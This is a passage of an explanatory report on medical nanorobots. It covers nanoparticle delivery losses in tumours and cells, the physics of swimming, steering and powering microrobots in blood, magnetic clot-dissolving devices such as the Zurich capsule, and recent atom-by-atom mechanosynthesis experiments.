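*Approaches to Improve Macromolecule and Nanoparticle Accumulation* replies that if exposure were so high, success in animals should have carried over to patients, which on the whole it hasn't. This isn't decisive, since cancer treatments fail in people for many reasons besides delivery. The critics probably have the better measure for an ordinary drug, but Wilhelm's is more relevant to a nanorobot. A machine meant to inspect and repair particular cells has to reach them, and every machine that ends up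 in the liver has to be tolerated there or removed.

### Getting into a cell

Nanoparticles that reach a tumour can still miss its cancer cells. In *Quantifying the ligand-coated nanoparticle delivery to cancer cells in solid tumors*, Dai, Wilhelm and colleagues (2018) coated gold and silica particles with one of two molecules that cancer cells bind, either folic acid or trastuzumab, an antibody used against breast cancer. They injected the particles into mice and found that fewer than 14 in a million reached the intended cells. Only 2 in every 100 cancer cells had any contact with a particle. Most of the particles inside the tumours had stuck in the mesh of fibres between the cells or been swallowed by macrophages near the blood vessels. These results came from ordinary doses. At doses above Ouyang's threshold, particles reached up to 93% of the cells in a tumour, so a large enough dose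 can reduce this loss considerably.

Particles that carry RNA face one more barrier. A cell takes in a particle by folding its outer membrane around it, which leaves the particle inside a closed bubble called an endosome. The endosome grows more acidic and eventually merges with a compartment that digests its contents. The RNA is useful only if it escapes into the main body of the cell before then. Chemists therefore use lipids that become positively charged in acid. These lipids are attracted to the negatively charged lipids in the endosome's membrane and can disrupt it enough to let some RNA through.

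The best-known measurement of this step comes from Gilleron and colleagues, who attached gold to short strands of RNA to make them visible under an electron microscope and estimated that 1 to 2% escaped. *Rewriting Tumor Entry Rules* points out that this was one kind of particle in HeLa cells, a laboratory line, and that other combinations of particle and cell may behave differently. A 2026 study in living animals estimated that about 8% of another particle's material escaped in the liver within half an hour. *Beyond Uptake in Cancer Lipid Nanomedicines*, which reports both figures, warns against comparing them directly because the organ, dose, timing and method differ.

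There may be more than one barrier to overcome. In *Cellular and biophysical barriers to lipid nanoparticle mediated delivery of RNA*, Johansson and colleagues watched the process in live cells. Many of the endosomes with the kind of damage that should let RNA escape contained no detectable RNA, and those that did contain it released only a small part. The RNA often separated inside the cell from the lipid that causes this damage, so the two could end up in different endosomes.

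Putting these measurements together shows how quickly the losses multiply. The table starts with a million particles.

| Point in the journey | Share of the injected dose | Particles left | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 100% | 1,000,000 | |
| Not taken up by the liver | 30% | 300,000 | *Effect of removing Kupffer cells on nanoparticle tumor delivery* |
| In the tumour | 0.7% | 7,000 | Wilhelm and colleagues |
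| At the targeted cancer cells | 0.0014% | 14 | Dai and colleagues |
| Cargo released inside those cells | 0.000028% | 0.28 | 2% escape, the upper figure in *Rewriting Tumor Entry Rules* |

About 30%, 2.3%, 0.2% and 2% of the particles reaching each successive step survive it, so about one in 3.6 million delivers its contents into a cancer cell. A dose of a trillion particles would result in about 280,000 deliveries, in a tumour that might have a billion cells.

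The table is an illustration rather than a prediction, because its figures come from different particles in different animals, and gold spheres don't carry RNA. It also treats the steps as sequential, although the liver and the tumour compete for the same particles. That is why removing the Kupffer cells improved delivery by up to 150 times, whereas adding back the 70% that the liver takes would only have tripled it. But the arithmetic shows why improving one step so often disappoints. Even if every particle in the tumour reached a cancer cell, 99.3% of the dose would still have gone elsewhere.

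### Where nanoparticles work

The approved products succeeded without beating these odds. Doxil avoids the last steps of the journey because doxorubicin is a small molecule that can leave the liposome and enter cells on its own. Doxil's main advantage, which doesn't depend on finding tumours, is that it damages the heart less than free doxorubicin does, because a liposome is too big to pass easily through the walls of healthy blood vessels there. *New Avenues for Nanoparticle-Related Therapies* attributes the improvement of both Doxil and Abraxane, a form of the drug paclitaxel bound to the blood protein albumin, over the bare drugs to lower toxicity. Iminova and colleagues report that doxorubicin also suppresses the immune cells that would otherwise clear repeated doses of PEG-coated liposomes more quickly, which may be why patients on Doxil haven't shown this faster clearance.

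Patisiran treats a hereditary disease in which a faulty protein called transthyretin builds up and damages the nerves. The liver makes nearly all of this protein, so the drug has to go there. Its lipid nanoparticles pick up a blood protein that normally carries fats, and liver cells take them in through receptors meant for cholesterol particles. *Mechanisms and determinants of mRNA Lipid Nanoparticle biodistribution* lists these receptors among the main ways into cells. The protein coat, which causes many problems elsewhere, therefore helps to deliver the drug. Patisiran also needs little RNA, since one strand can help destroy many copies of the messenger RNA that it matches.

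Ferumoxytol, the approved iron oxide particle mentioned in *Nanoparticle Platforms in Cancer Immunotherapy*, relies on capture by macrophages to treat iron deficiency. Macrophages in the liver and spleen swallow the particles, break them down and pass the iron on, as they do with iron from old red blood cells.

The mRNA vaccines did not need many particles to reach a particular place. A nurse injects them into a muscle, where nearby cells and immune cells make some of the viral protein, and the immune system then amplifies its own response. A drug that has to replace a missing protein throughout an organ does not benefit from this amplification. *Messenger RNA vaccines and beyond* also notes that disrupting the endosome membrane more strongly to release more RNA can increase inflammation or poison the cell.

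Gene editing fits the same pattern. In 2025 doctors at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia treated a baby with a severe liver-enzyme deficiency, using an editor designed for his mutation and carried in lipid nanoparticles. The target was again the liver. An edit is also permanent, so each cell needs only one successful delivery, whereas a drug that blocks a protein has to be delivered repeatedly.

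Researchers now want to use similar particles to reprogram immune cells inside the body, for example to make them attack a cancer. This is harder because the target cells are scattered through the blood, spleen and lymph nodes, and the liver takes up particles before they can reach them. *Delivering the future of immunotherapy*, a 2026 review, puts endosomal escape below 10% for standard particles and reports that small improvements in escape produce disproportionately large gains in editing. Reprogrammed immune cells can also multiply, so a treatment might work even if the particles reach only a small fraction of the target cells.

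Bourguignon and colleagues still count accumulation in the liver among the main obstacles to wider use of drug-carrying nanoparticles. This accumulation made patisiran possible, because that drug acts in the liver, but it hinders almost all nanoparticle drugs aimed at other organs.

### Would a motor help?

Microrobots are supposed to do better than passive particles because they move. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Micro/nanorobotics for sepsis diagnosis and therapy*, count a device as a robot only if it propels itself or an outside field drives it. They expect such devices to reach infected tissue that passive particles can't, but they list biosafety and efficient propulsion inside the body among the problems still to be solved.

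Better propulsion would not remove the first barriers, because a motor does not stop proteins from sticking to a device's surface or keep the device away from the liver. The heart pumps roughly the body's whole blood volume every minute, and about a quarter of that flow goes through the liver, so a free-floating device will arrive there within minutes however well it swims. Magnets might hold some devices near their target, but any that escape will meet the same Kupffer cells that liposomes do.

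Movement could be more useful after that, because a device that can push might get through mucus, a film of bacteria or the fibres that trapped most of Dai's particles. But many microrobots are at least ten times as wide as a drug particle, and if Sindhwani and colleagues are right that particles mostly enter tumours through the lining cells, a larger object may have more trouble getting in. *Construction and Functional Engineering of Bio-Integrated Micro/Nanorobots for Theranostic Applications* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists immune clearance, vessel walls, mucus and the mesh between cells as problems that artificial microrobots still face.

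Engineers mainly protect these devices from the body's defences by disguising them. *Magnetic nanorobots in oncology* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a magnetic helix wrapped in human platelet membrane, which helped it stay in the bloodstream longer. Other researchers have coated gold wires with a mixture of red cell and platelet membrane and used ultrasound to drive them through samples of whole blood. Researchers first developed these coatings for passive particles, and the sepsis review classes them as passive parts fixed to a moving body. A device in the blood probably needs both a motor to move it and a coating to disguise it.

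A more radical option is to use a living cell as the vehicle. Wu and colleagues describe work in which researchers loaded magnetic, drug-carrying gel particles into neutrophils, white blood cells that travel to inflamed tissue by themselves. The particles were toxic to the cells, and only about 30% of the loaded cells survived. When the researchers wrapped the particles in bacterial membrane, which neutrophils readily swallow, before loading them, 78% survived, close to the 81% for cells carrying nothing. Carrying the drug inside an immune cell gets around immune clearance, but the drug then goes where neutrophils go.

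In animals, microrobots have done best in places a doctor can reach without sending anything through the bloodstream. The zinc microrockets of 2015 ran in the stomach. Ju and colleagues give later examples, including algae that carried antibiotics to treat pneumonia and enzyme-driven particles for bladder cancer, and Wu and colleagues mention scaffolds carrying stem cells to repair cartilage in rabbits' knees. The makers of approved nanoparticle drugs have also done best where they could avoid the hardest steps.

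Freitas's designs would have to stay in the blood. A dose of respirocytes that matched the body's red cells would contain about 5 trillion devices, and a dose of microbivores about 100 billion. Scaling Ouyang's threshold by body weight from a mouse to a person gives something like 3.5 quadrillion particles, so neither dose would come close to overwhelming the liver. The respirocyte dose would fall short even allowing for the fact that a respirocyte has roughly a hundred times the surface area of one of Ouyang's coated particles. Each device would therefore need a surface that macrophages ignore for as long as it was in use. At about a micrometre across, it would be the size of a bacterium, which is what macrophages are best at catching.

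A respirocyte would stay inside the blood vessels, so it would face only the protein coat and the macrophages. A machine meant to repair cells from the inside would face every step in the table. Biological barriers have clearly slowed nanoparticle drugs and microrobots, which exist and can be injected, but they can't be why nobody has built a respirocyte, because no respirocyte has ever reached a bloodstream.

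## Power, propulsion and steering inside the body

Engineers have been driving small devices through liquids for about thirty years, though nobody has had to power or steer a respirocyte. The technology roadmap by Ju and colleagues traces the field from a millimetre-scale magnetic corkscrew in 1996 to enzyme-driven particles that treated bladder cancer in 2024. More than a hundred researchers signed the roadmap, and they concede that the use of working devices "remains limited". They list propulsion first among the challenges because a liquid behaves very differently around something the size of a cell.

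### Why small machines swim badly

A person who pushes off from the side of a pool glides for several metres. A bacterium that stops swimming comes to rest within a distance shorter than the width of an atom. The Reynolds number captures the difference by comparing a body's inertia, which keeps it moving, with the viscosity of the liquid, which stops it:

Re = ρvL/μ

Here ρ is the density of the liquid, v is the body's speed, L is its length and μ is the liquid's viscosity. Water has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a viscosity of about 0.001 pascal-seconds. A device one micrometre long that moves at 10 micrometres a second, roughly the pace of a bacterium, has a Reynolds number of 1,000 × 0.00001 × 0.000001 ÷ 0.001, or 0.00001. For a human swimmer, the Reynolds number is over a million.

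The American physicist Edward Purcell explained how swimming works without inertia in *Life at Low Reynolds Number*, a lecture published in 1977. The flow around such a swimmer depends only on how its shape is changing at that instant. A fast stroke carries it no farther than a slow one, and reversing the stroke returns it to where it began. Purcell's example was a scallop, which swims by opening slowly and snapping shut. A scallop the size of a bacterium would move one way as it closed and the same distance back as it opened, however fast it closed. Any body with a single hinge has this problem, because a hinge can only open and close.

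A small swimmer needs a stroke that looks different when played backwards, or it will make no progress. Bacteria turn a corkscrew, and sperm send a wave along a flexible tail. Ju and colleagues include a theoretical design from 2004 in which two rods connect three balls in a row. The device creeps along when the left rod shortens, then the right, and then they lengthen in the same order. Chemical motors avoid the problem because they have no stroke. The metal rods of 2004 react with a fuel in the water and drive a current of charged particles along their surface. Purcell's result rules out the simplest designs, but it has not delayed the field much, since the 1996 device was already a corkscrew.

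Random thermal motion is harder to avoid. Water molecules hit a small object unevenly from all sides, which jostles and turns it. By the standard formulas, a sphere one micrometre across loses its heading in about 0.4 seconds. At 10 micrometres a second, it travels only 4 micrometres in that time. It could cross a millimetre in 100 seconds if it kept straight, but the trip takes about three and a half hours if its direction changes at random about every 4 micrometres.

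The time an object can hold its heading grows with the cube of its width. A sphere 10 micrometres across holds its heading for about six minutes, while a 200-nanometre particle loses it in three milliseconds. An external magnetic field can keep a magnetic device pointing the right way, but a self-contained nanorobot would have to detect and correct each error itself.

He Qiang's team at the Harbin Institute of Technology works at the small end of this range. A China Youth Daily article by 杨 (2026), *机器人“钻”进血管能干啥*, describes flask-shaped particles about 200 nanometres long, made of materials such as proteins and the fats found in egg yolk. An enzyme on each particle reacts with glucose in the blood and pushes it along. He Qiang says the particles can sense acidity and travel towards tumours, which are slightly acidic. But thermal motion strongly affects a particle that small. A motor driving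 it at 10 micrometres a second would make it spread through still liquid only about 4% faster than with no motor. A steady bias towards acid could still add up over time, but not in moving blood. Clots give off no acid trail, so to reach them the team adds a magnet, medical imaging and a computer that plans the route. The work has reached animal tests, and He Qiang says clinical use is still a long way off.

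### Magnets against the bloodstream

Many groups leave the motor outside the body and move the device with magnets. Bradley Nelson of ETH Zurich says in BBC Science Focus' *This magnet-powered micro-robot could soon swim through your bloodstream* that they use magnets because magnetic fields reach deep into the body. But magnetic force also weakens as the device gets smaller.

A magnet pulls on a device in proportion to the amount of magnetic material in it, so the pull falls with the cube of the device's width. At low Reynolds numbers, drag is proportional to width times speed. The device reaches its top speed when the two forces balance, so that speed falls with the square of the width. If engineers shrink a device to a tenth of its width, the pull drops to a thousandth, the drag at a given speed drops to a tenth, and the top speed drops to a hundredth.

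The table applies this to solid balls of magnetite, a magnetic iron oxide, in water. It assumes a magnetic field that changes by one tesla per metre, about 25 times as steep as the gradients an ordinary hospital MRI scanner uses to make images.

| Width of ball | Top speed | Narrowest vessels it could pass through | Typical speed of blood there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 micrometre | 0.03 mm a second | Capillaries | 0.5 to 1 mm a second |
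| 10 micrometres | 3 mm a second | Arterioles, which feed the capillaries | 5 to 10 mm a second |
| 100 micrometres | 140 mm a second | Small arteries | 50 to 100 mm a second |

The smallest ball is at least 15 times too slow to hold its place in a capillary. The largest can move faster than the flow in water, but blood in an artery is three or four times as viscous, which would cut the ball's speed to about 60 millimetres a second. These figures also overstate the speed of a useful device, which has to carry a drug as well as a magnet.

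A magnetic field moves a small device better by twisting it than by pulling it. The twist falls with the cube of the device's width, but so does the drag on a spinning body, so a small device can turn as fast as a large one. As a rolling wheel or corkscrew shrinks, it therefore loses speed only in proportion to its width. Medical Xpress (2019) describes magnetic beads, each about the size of a blood cell, that form chains and then wheels when a field acts on them. The wheels roll much faster than most microrobots swim.

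Devices can also keep to the edge of a vessel, where friction with the wall slows the blood. In a vessel 100 micrometres wide, the blood half a micrometre from the wall moves at about 4% of the average speed. In a laboratory test in 2021, another ETH group, led by Daniel Ahmed, got small vehicles to travel against a current. Sound waves helped by pushing the vehicles towards the wall. Bionity's *Swimming upstream on sound waves* says that travelling against a current had been a major challenge.

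Another answer is to use many particles at once. A magnetic field makes them clump, and the clump behaves like a single larger object and moves as fast as one. This is one reason so many papers describe swarms. However, the field acts on identical devices in much the same way, so an operator can steer the swarm but can't send each member to a different cell.

### The power budget

Moving slowly takes very little power. A sphere one micrometre across, moving at 10 micrometres a second, needs about a millionth of a picowatt (a trillionth of a watt) to overcome drag. Even a motor that wasted 99% of its energy would need only a ten-thousandth of a picowatt. But the power needed rises with the square of the speed. To hold its place in an artery where blood flows at 20 centimetres a second, the same device with the same motor would need about 40,000 picowatts.

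In *Chemical Power for Microscopic Robots in Capillaries* (2010), Tad Hogg and Robert Freitas modelled robots of about one micrometre that sit in rings on a capillary wall and burn glucose from the blood. They estimated that each robot could produce up to several tens of picowatts. Oxygen limits this power because burning one molecule of glucose takes six of oxygen, and the liquid part of blood holds roughly fifty times as much glucose as dissolved oxygen. A robot carrying an oxygen tank could produce short bursts of power a hundred to a thousand times as strong.

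This is more than enough for a device that drifts with the blood, as a respirocyte would, but about a thousandth of what one would need to hold its position in an artery. If each of the 5 trillion respirocytes in a full dose drew 20 picowatts, together they would use 100 watts, about as much as the whole body of a resting adult, and they would burn the oxygen they were supposed to deliver. Respirocytes would therefore have to run on much less than the maximum most of the time.

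Sensing and computing have to draw on the same power budget. Ordinary chips use very roughly a thousandth of a picojoule each time a transistor switches, so 10 picowatts can power about 10,000 switches a second. The respirocyte's computer was supposed to handle about 10,000 bits a second, and one bit usually takes many switches. A flat chip that fitted inside the sphere would also have room for only about 200 of today's densest transistors, whereas the Apple II's processor had around 3,500. The respirocyte needs a kind of computer that does not exist yet, even though its computing task is modest.

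An outside source could supply more power, but each has a drawback:

- **Ultrasound** at the US limit for diagnostic scans would bring about 6,000 picowatts to the cross-section of a one-micrometre device. The device could capture only a little of that, because the sound waves are hundreds of times as long as it is. Shorter waves would suit it better, but tissue absorbs them sooner. Ultrasound is more useful for pushing: Ju and colleagues list metal wires that it drove in 2012 and a motor that it moved inside living cells in 2014.
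- **Light** fades quickly in tissue. Even near-infrared light, which penetrates best, falls to less than a thousandth of its strength within about three centimetres.
- **Magnetic fields** pass through the body almost unchanged, but a coil that fits on a one-micrometre device would pick up next to no electricity. They supply force, and leave nothing over for a computer.

The first chemical motors ran on hydrogen peroxide, which harms tissue. Researchers then looked for fuels that the body already contains. The roadmap lists a rocket that ran on stomach acid in 2012 and a motor that ran on urea, a waste product in urine, in 2015. These fuels work only in certain parts of the body, because the stomach has plenty of acid and the bladder plenty of urea, but blood has little of either.

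### Computers the size of a grain of salt

In December 2025, Marc Miskin's group at the University of Pennsylvania and David Blaauw's at the University of Michigan reported the smallest robots so far to combine a programmable computer, sensors and a means of propulsion. Each measures about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres. Solar cells cover most of the surface and produce about 75 nanowatts under LED light. Electrodes push on charged particles in the surrounding liquid, and the moving liquid carries the robot along at up to one body length a second. Purcell's result about swimming strokes does not apply to the robot because it has no moving parts.

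The researchers program the robots with flashes of light. In one task, the robots measured the water temperature to within about a third of a degree and reported it through a pattern of wiggles, which the researchers read through a microscope. The robots therefore sense, decide and act, as forecasters promised nanorobots would.

These robots operate in a laboratory dish, though, and their design would not transfer easily to a patient. Neither the light that powers them nor the microscope would reach a deep organ. They are also far larger than forecast, with nearly six million times the volume of a respirocyte. If engineers shrank the design to one micrometre across, the solar cells would collect about one picowatt under the same light, leaving the circuits, which already use very little power, with a tiny fraction of their present supply. The work is probably the best evidence that onboard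 computing is possible at a scale just visible to the naked eye, but that scale is still far larger than a cell.

### Finding the device in the body

An operator steering a device from outside the body has to know where it is. *Translating Milli/Microrobots with A Value-Centered Readiness Framework* (Ceylan, Sinibaldi and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats imaging equipment as part of the robot system, as it does the magnets, the software and the tools for inserting and retrieving the device. It distinguishes millirobots, which measure about 0.1 to 10 millimetres and can be tracked individually with standard scanners, from microrobots, which are smaller and often work in swarms.

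Doctors usually use X-ray video to guide a catheter, the thin tube they thread through blood vessels, so hospitals already have the equipment. The device has to contain something dense enough to show up, and the patient and staff receive a dose of radiation. At 15 images a second, a device travelling with the blood at 20 centimetres a second moves 13 millimetres between images, which may take it past the next fork in the vessel.

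Ultrasound uses no ionising radiation, but bone and gas block it, which makes the adult brain and the lungs difficult to image. At a common setting of five million cycles a second, the waves are 0.3 millimetres long, and the image can't show much that is smaller. A swarm appears as a bright smudge. Some groups now use software that finds the smudge in the image and moves the magnet accordingly.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can reveal magnetic devices that are too small for the other imaging methods, because a magnetic object distorts the picture around it and leaves a dark patch much larger than itself. But the scanner's main magnet is always on and keeps the device pointing in one direction, so the device can't move by rolling or by turning like a corkscrew. The operator can only pull it with the scanner's weak magnetic gradients. A ball of magnetite one micrometre wide would move at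 about one micrometre a second.

The method does work on larger objects. In 2007 Sylvain Martel's group in Montreal used an ordinary hospital scanner to steer a metal bead 1.5 millimetres wide along the carotid artery of a living pig, at an average of 10 centimetres a second. If a bead of that size counts as a microrobot, animal tests began eight years before the test of zinc microrockets that Ju and colleagues name as the first.

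The choice of scanner depends on the operation. Ceylan and colleagues describe a man with hardened arteries 1.5 to 2.5 millimetres wide in his lower leg, where a device would have to show up on X-ray. For surgery on the placenta of unborn twins, doctors work mainly by ultrasound, and the device would have to be soft and under two millimetres wide. A doctor could not follow a single cell-sized machine in either case, so Freitas's designs would have had to navigate for themselves or signal their position in some other way.

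### The Zurich capsule

Nelson's laboratory built the most complete microrobot system so far, which *Science* published in November 2025. *Clinically Ready Magnetic Microrobots for Targeted Therapies* (Landers, Hertle and colleagues, 2025) describes a dissolvable ball of gelatine 1.69 millimetres wide. It contains a drug, iron oxide particles for the magnets to act on, and tantalum, a dense metal that blocks X-rays and so makes the ball visible on a scan. Popular Science's *These tiny robots swim through your blood to fight strokes* wrongly calls the tantalum a "radioactive tracer".

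The three ingredients compete for space, and the brain's arteries limit how large the capsule can be. Landers, the first author, told Robotics and Automation News (2025) that the difficulty was making such a small capsule magnetic enough. Volume scales with the cube of width, so a capsule half as wide would hold an eighth as much iron oxide and drug.

A doctor would use the system in stages:

1. The doctor threads a catheter through the blood vessels to the region of the clot and releases the capsule there. The capsule covers only the last part of the journey by itself.
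2. Electromagnets around the patient move it. A rotating field rolls it along the vessel wall at 3.7 millimetres a second. A field gradient can pull it upstream against a flow of up to 21.2 centimetres a second. The third method lets the blood carry the capsule and only pulls it sideways at a fork, so that it enters the right branch.
3. At the clot, a rapidly alternating magnetic field heats the iron oxide. The gelatine melts and releases the drug.

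The last step posed a chemical problem because heat also damages tissue plasminogen activator (tPA), the protein doctors use to dissolve clots. A professor at the University of Würzburg, a partner in the project, said the big challenge was finding a temperature at which the capsule falls apart but the tPA still works.

The team tested the capsule in silicone copies of human blood vessels, then in live pigs, where they followed it by X-ray, and in the fluid around a sheep's brain. In a bench test, the capsule took the correct branch of a Y-shaped tube over 95% of the time, which is a good result for that setting. News reports gave this success rate, and Robotics and Automation News mentioned the animals in the same sentence. The animal experiments show that the equipment works around a large living body, but they don't provide a comparable success rate.

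The capsule also avoids the physical problems that smaller swimmers face. When it holds its position against that flow, its Reynolds number in blood is about 100, ten million times that of the one-micrometre device. Thermal motion has no noticeable effect on it. It can move against arterial blood because it is about as large as the arteries allow, with nearly five billion times the volume of a respirocyte.

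### Clots and other still places

Much of the recent work concerns blood clots. One physical reason is that a blocked vessel has little or no flow, so a device does not have to move against the current once it gets there. The still blood also slows ordinary drugs. Without a current, a protein such as tPA takes over two hours to diffuse one millimetre, so a device that only stirs the liquid beside the clot could be useful.

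In 2026, Simone Schürle's group at ETH Zurich used a rotating magnetic field to move microrobots end over end through blood vessels (Atkinson, *Tiny robots can tumble through blood vessels to help dissolve blood clots*, 2026). The tumbling drives currents in the blood, which bring more of a clot-dissolving drug to the clot. In preliminary tests on pigs, clots dissolved about ten times as fast as they did with the drug alone. The idea came from bacteria that orient themselves using magnetic particles they carry. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Микророботы под управлением магнитного поля ускорили растворение тромбов в десять раз* (2026), the group still has to show that the devices are safe, that doctors can remove them afterwards and that they work in different kinds of vessel.

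Medical Xpress had already reported a tenfold gain for the rolling microwheels in 2019. *Retrievable tPA-anchored nanorobots may improve thrombolysis in ischaemic stroke* (Cheung, 2024) reports a twentyfold gain for magnetic particles from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, with a dose of tPA 42 times lower than usual. Euronews' *CiliaVine, el microrrobot magnético que disuelve coágulos* (2026) reports a 42% gain for CiliaVine, a magnetic robot covered in tiny hairs. These gains can't be ranked because the clots, doses and comparison treatments differ. Tests in pigs are a better sign of progress than the size of the reported gain, because a pig's blood vessels are much more like a patient's than a mouse's vessels or a plastic tube are.

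Other groups break clots up by force. Islam Khalil at the University of Twente and Michiel Warlé at the Radboudumc hospital in Nijmegen drove magnetic screws into a clot inside a sheep's iliac artery and removed enough of it to restore blood flow. Their team chose that artery partly because it is straight and easy to reach, so the experiment was a better test of the drilling than of the steering. They compared drilling, a dissolving drug and the two together. The combination was the safest and most consistent, because drilling leaves fragments that can travel downstream and block another vessel. A related design, covered by the American Institute of Physics, pushes through the clot first and then releases the drug.

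Researchers have also turned to parts of the body where blood flow is not an obstacle. A team from ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich used steerable microrobots to bring stem cells to injured spinal cords, and Netzwoche's *Mikroroboter reparieren Rückenmark* (2026) reports that the treated animals moved markedly better. Physics World describes an experiment in which a catheter delivered magnetic particles to a 3D-printed model of human cartilage. An oscillating field joined the particles into chains, an external field guided the chains to the damaged spot, and a gel released the drug. The operators then steered the magnetic parts back to the starting point and collected them with a magnetic catheter.

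Microrobots often leave their magnetic particles behind, which can provoke the immune system or damage tissue, so retrieval deserves more attention than it usually gets. The Harbin team addresses this by using materials that break down in the body. Bringing iron-based devices back out doubles the steering, and the operator has to find every piece.

### Who does the sensing and deciding

The table compares three of these devices with the respirocyte.

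| | Width | Source of motion | What steers it | Most advanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respirocyte | 1 micrometre | The bloodstream | Drifts; an onboard computer runs its pumps | None |
| Harbin particle | 0.2 micrometres | Glucose in the blood, plus magnets | Acidity near tumours; outside magnets for clots | Animals |
| Pennsylvania–Michigan robot | 200 by 300 micrometres | Light | An onboard program | Laboratory dish |
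| Zurich capsule | 1,690 micrometres | Magnets and the bloodstream | An operator | Pigs and a sheep |

The Harbin particle is smaller than a respirocyte and has been tested in animals, but it has no computer, so it is closer to a nanoparticle drug with a motor. The Pennsylvania–Michigan robot has a computer but has been tested only in a dish. The Zurich capsule works in large animals but makes no decisions. The doctor sees the clot on a scan, chooses the route and decides when to release the drug. Popular Science notes that such capsules "technically aren't autonomous machines".

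The capsule can still be a good medical device with its sensing, power and decision-making outside the patient. A stroke doctor would probably rather keep control than leave it to the capsule, and equipment in the operating theatre can be as large and use as much power as it needs to. An operator can guide one capsule to one clot, but this arrangement wouldn't work for repairing the body cell by cell, because nobody could guide billions of machines to billions of separate cells.

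Ceylan and colleagues consider most devices to be proofs of concept that work in tightly controlled laboratory conditions. They partly blame academic rewards, which favour new ways of moving over reliable ones. The scaling laws may be a more basic reason why devices for the bloodstream have not shrunk towards the size Freitas imagined. Martel's 2007 bead was 1.5 millimetres wide. The Zurich capsule, which came eighteen years later, can carry a drug, dissolve and move against faster blood, but it is slightly larger.

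## Building machines at the scale of cells and molecules

Discussing medical nanorobots in Nanotech.biz's *Interview with Robert A. Freitas Jr. Part 2* (2005), Freitas conceded that "we don't know exactly how to build them yet". He expected the work to begin with mechanosynthesis, and researchers have now reached that step, though on silicon rather than diamond.

### Placing atoms one at a time

Physicists have moved single atoms since about 1990, when IBM researchers pushed xenon atoms across a nickel surface with a scanning tunnelling microscope. The microscope holds a sharp metal tip within about a nanometre of a surface and maps the atoms below by measuring the current that crosses the gap. Xenon atoms bind only weakly to nickel, so a push is enough to move them. Building a machine part requires strong chemical bonds between atoms, and the tip's own atoms take part in the reactions that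 form those bonds. Researchers often don't know how the tip's atoms are arranged, and the arrangement can change during an experiment.

Freitas and Merkle spent much of the 2000s designing better tips by computer. KurzweilAI's *Mechanosynthesis toolset is important new step toward the nanofactory* (2007) describes a set of nine, made only of carbon, hydrogen and germanium, including one that would place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. The experiments came from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a page on a company scientist's website, traces CBN Nano to Nanofactory Corporation, which Canadian Bank Note bought in 2017. For years CBN Nano's staff filed patents instead of publishing papers. The first paper on their tool molecules appeared in August 2025, according to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*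 (2025).

*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's method, which reverses the microscope's usual arrangement. The moving part is a silicon chip with a flat-topped peak that serves as the workpiece. The sharp points are molecules standing on the opposite surface. Each has three legs, a stiff cage with a germanium atom at the top, and a head of two carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. Chemists make these molecules in bulk, so every tool has the same structure.

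Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to place carbon. They worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, or −269°C:

1. **Clean the workpiece.** Heating the chip to 1,200°C leaves a flat terrace tens of nanometres wide on the peak. A layer of hydrogen then stops the silicon from reacting.
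2. **Choose a tool.** As the chip scans the surface opposite, each upright molecule produces an image of the peak. The operator picks a molecule that gives a clear one.
3. **Prepare the site.** Voltage pulses knock two hydrogen atoms off the silicon and leave two reactive spots.
4. **Uncap the tool.** A higher voltage removes the iodine, at a safe distance from the site.
5. **Place the carbon.** With the voltage off, the chip approaches the tool and withdraws, going 50 picometres deeper each time, about a fifth of an atom's width. Eventually the outer carbon atom bonds to the silicon. When the chip pulls back, the bond to the germanium breaks and both carbon atoms stay on the chip.
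6. **Check the result.** The operator moves to a fresh molecule and takes a new picture of the site.
7. **Repeat.** Each placement uses up one tool.

The largest pattern has 18 carbon atoms arranged in an X. The team also added carbon to carbon already in place, but the longest chain they intended to make had four atoms.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon. It deposited carbon in only 54% of attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead, which limited the team to about five steps in a row. They then swapped the tool's germanium atom for carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time, even at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

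| Operation | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove one silicon atom with the new tool | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

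These are impressive results for single reactions, but errors accumulate over a sequence. The four carbon steps in the table make a structure of eight atoms, and the chance of getting all four right at the first attempt is about 70%. Even a step that succeeds in 100 out of 100 trials could have a failure rate of nearly 4%. Blue and colleagues corrected one mistake by finding and removing a stray silicon atom. All the work comes from one company, which holds patents on the method and keeps the underlying data private, so other laboratories will need to repeat the experiments.

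None of it produced diamond, the material that Freitas expected laboratories to be building with by 2015. Reloading a used tool and making a separate part also remain to be done. Automation may be nearer. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Such a system could take over some of the repetitive work of aligning and checking.

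### Why the plan needed machines that build machines

Freitas's respirocyte design has 18 billion structural atoms, which is consistent with the device's size. Diamond packs about 176 atoms into a cubic nanometre, so 18 billion of them fill 0.10 cubic micrometres. The compressed gas takes up 0.24 cubic micrometres and the ballast water about 0.18, for a total of 0.52, the volume of a sphere one micrometre across.

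One tip placing one atom a second would take 570 years to build a single respirocyte, and a dose contains 5.36 trillion of them, or about 10²³ atoms. The artificial white cell in Freitas (2001), *Microbivores*, has 610 billion atoms and would take about 19,000 years.

| Atoms placed by each tip | Time for one respirocyte | Tips needed to make one dose in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a second | 570 years | 3,000 trillion |
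| 1,000 a second | 7 months | 3 trillion |
| 1 million a second | 5 hours | 3 billion |

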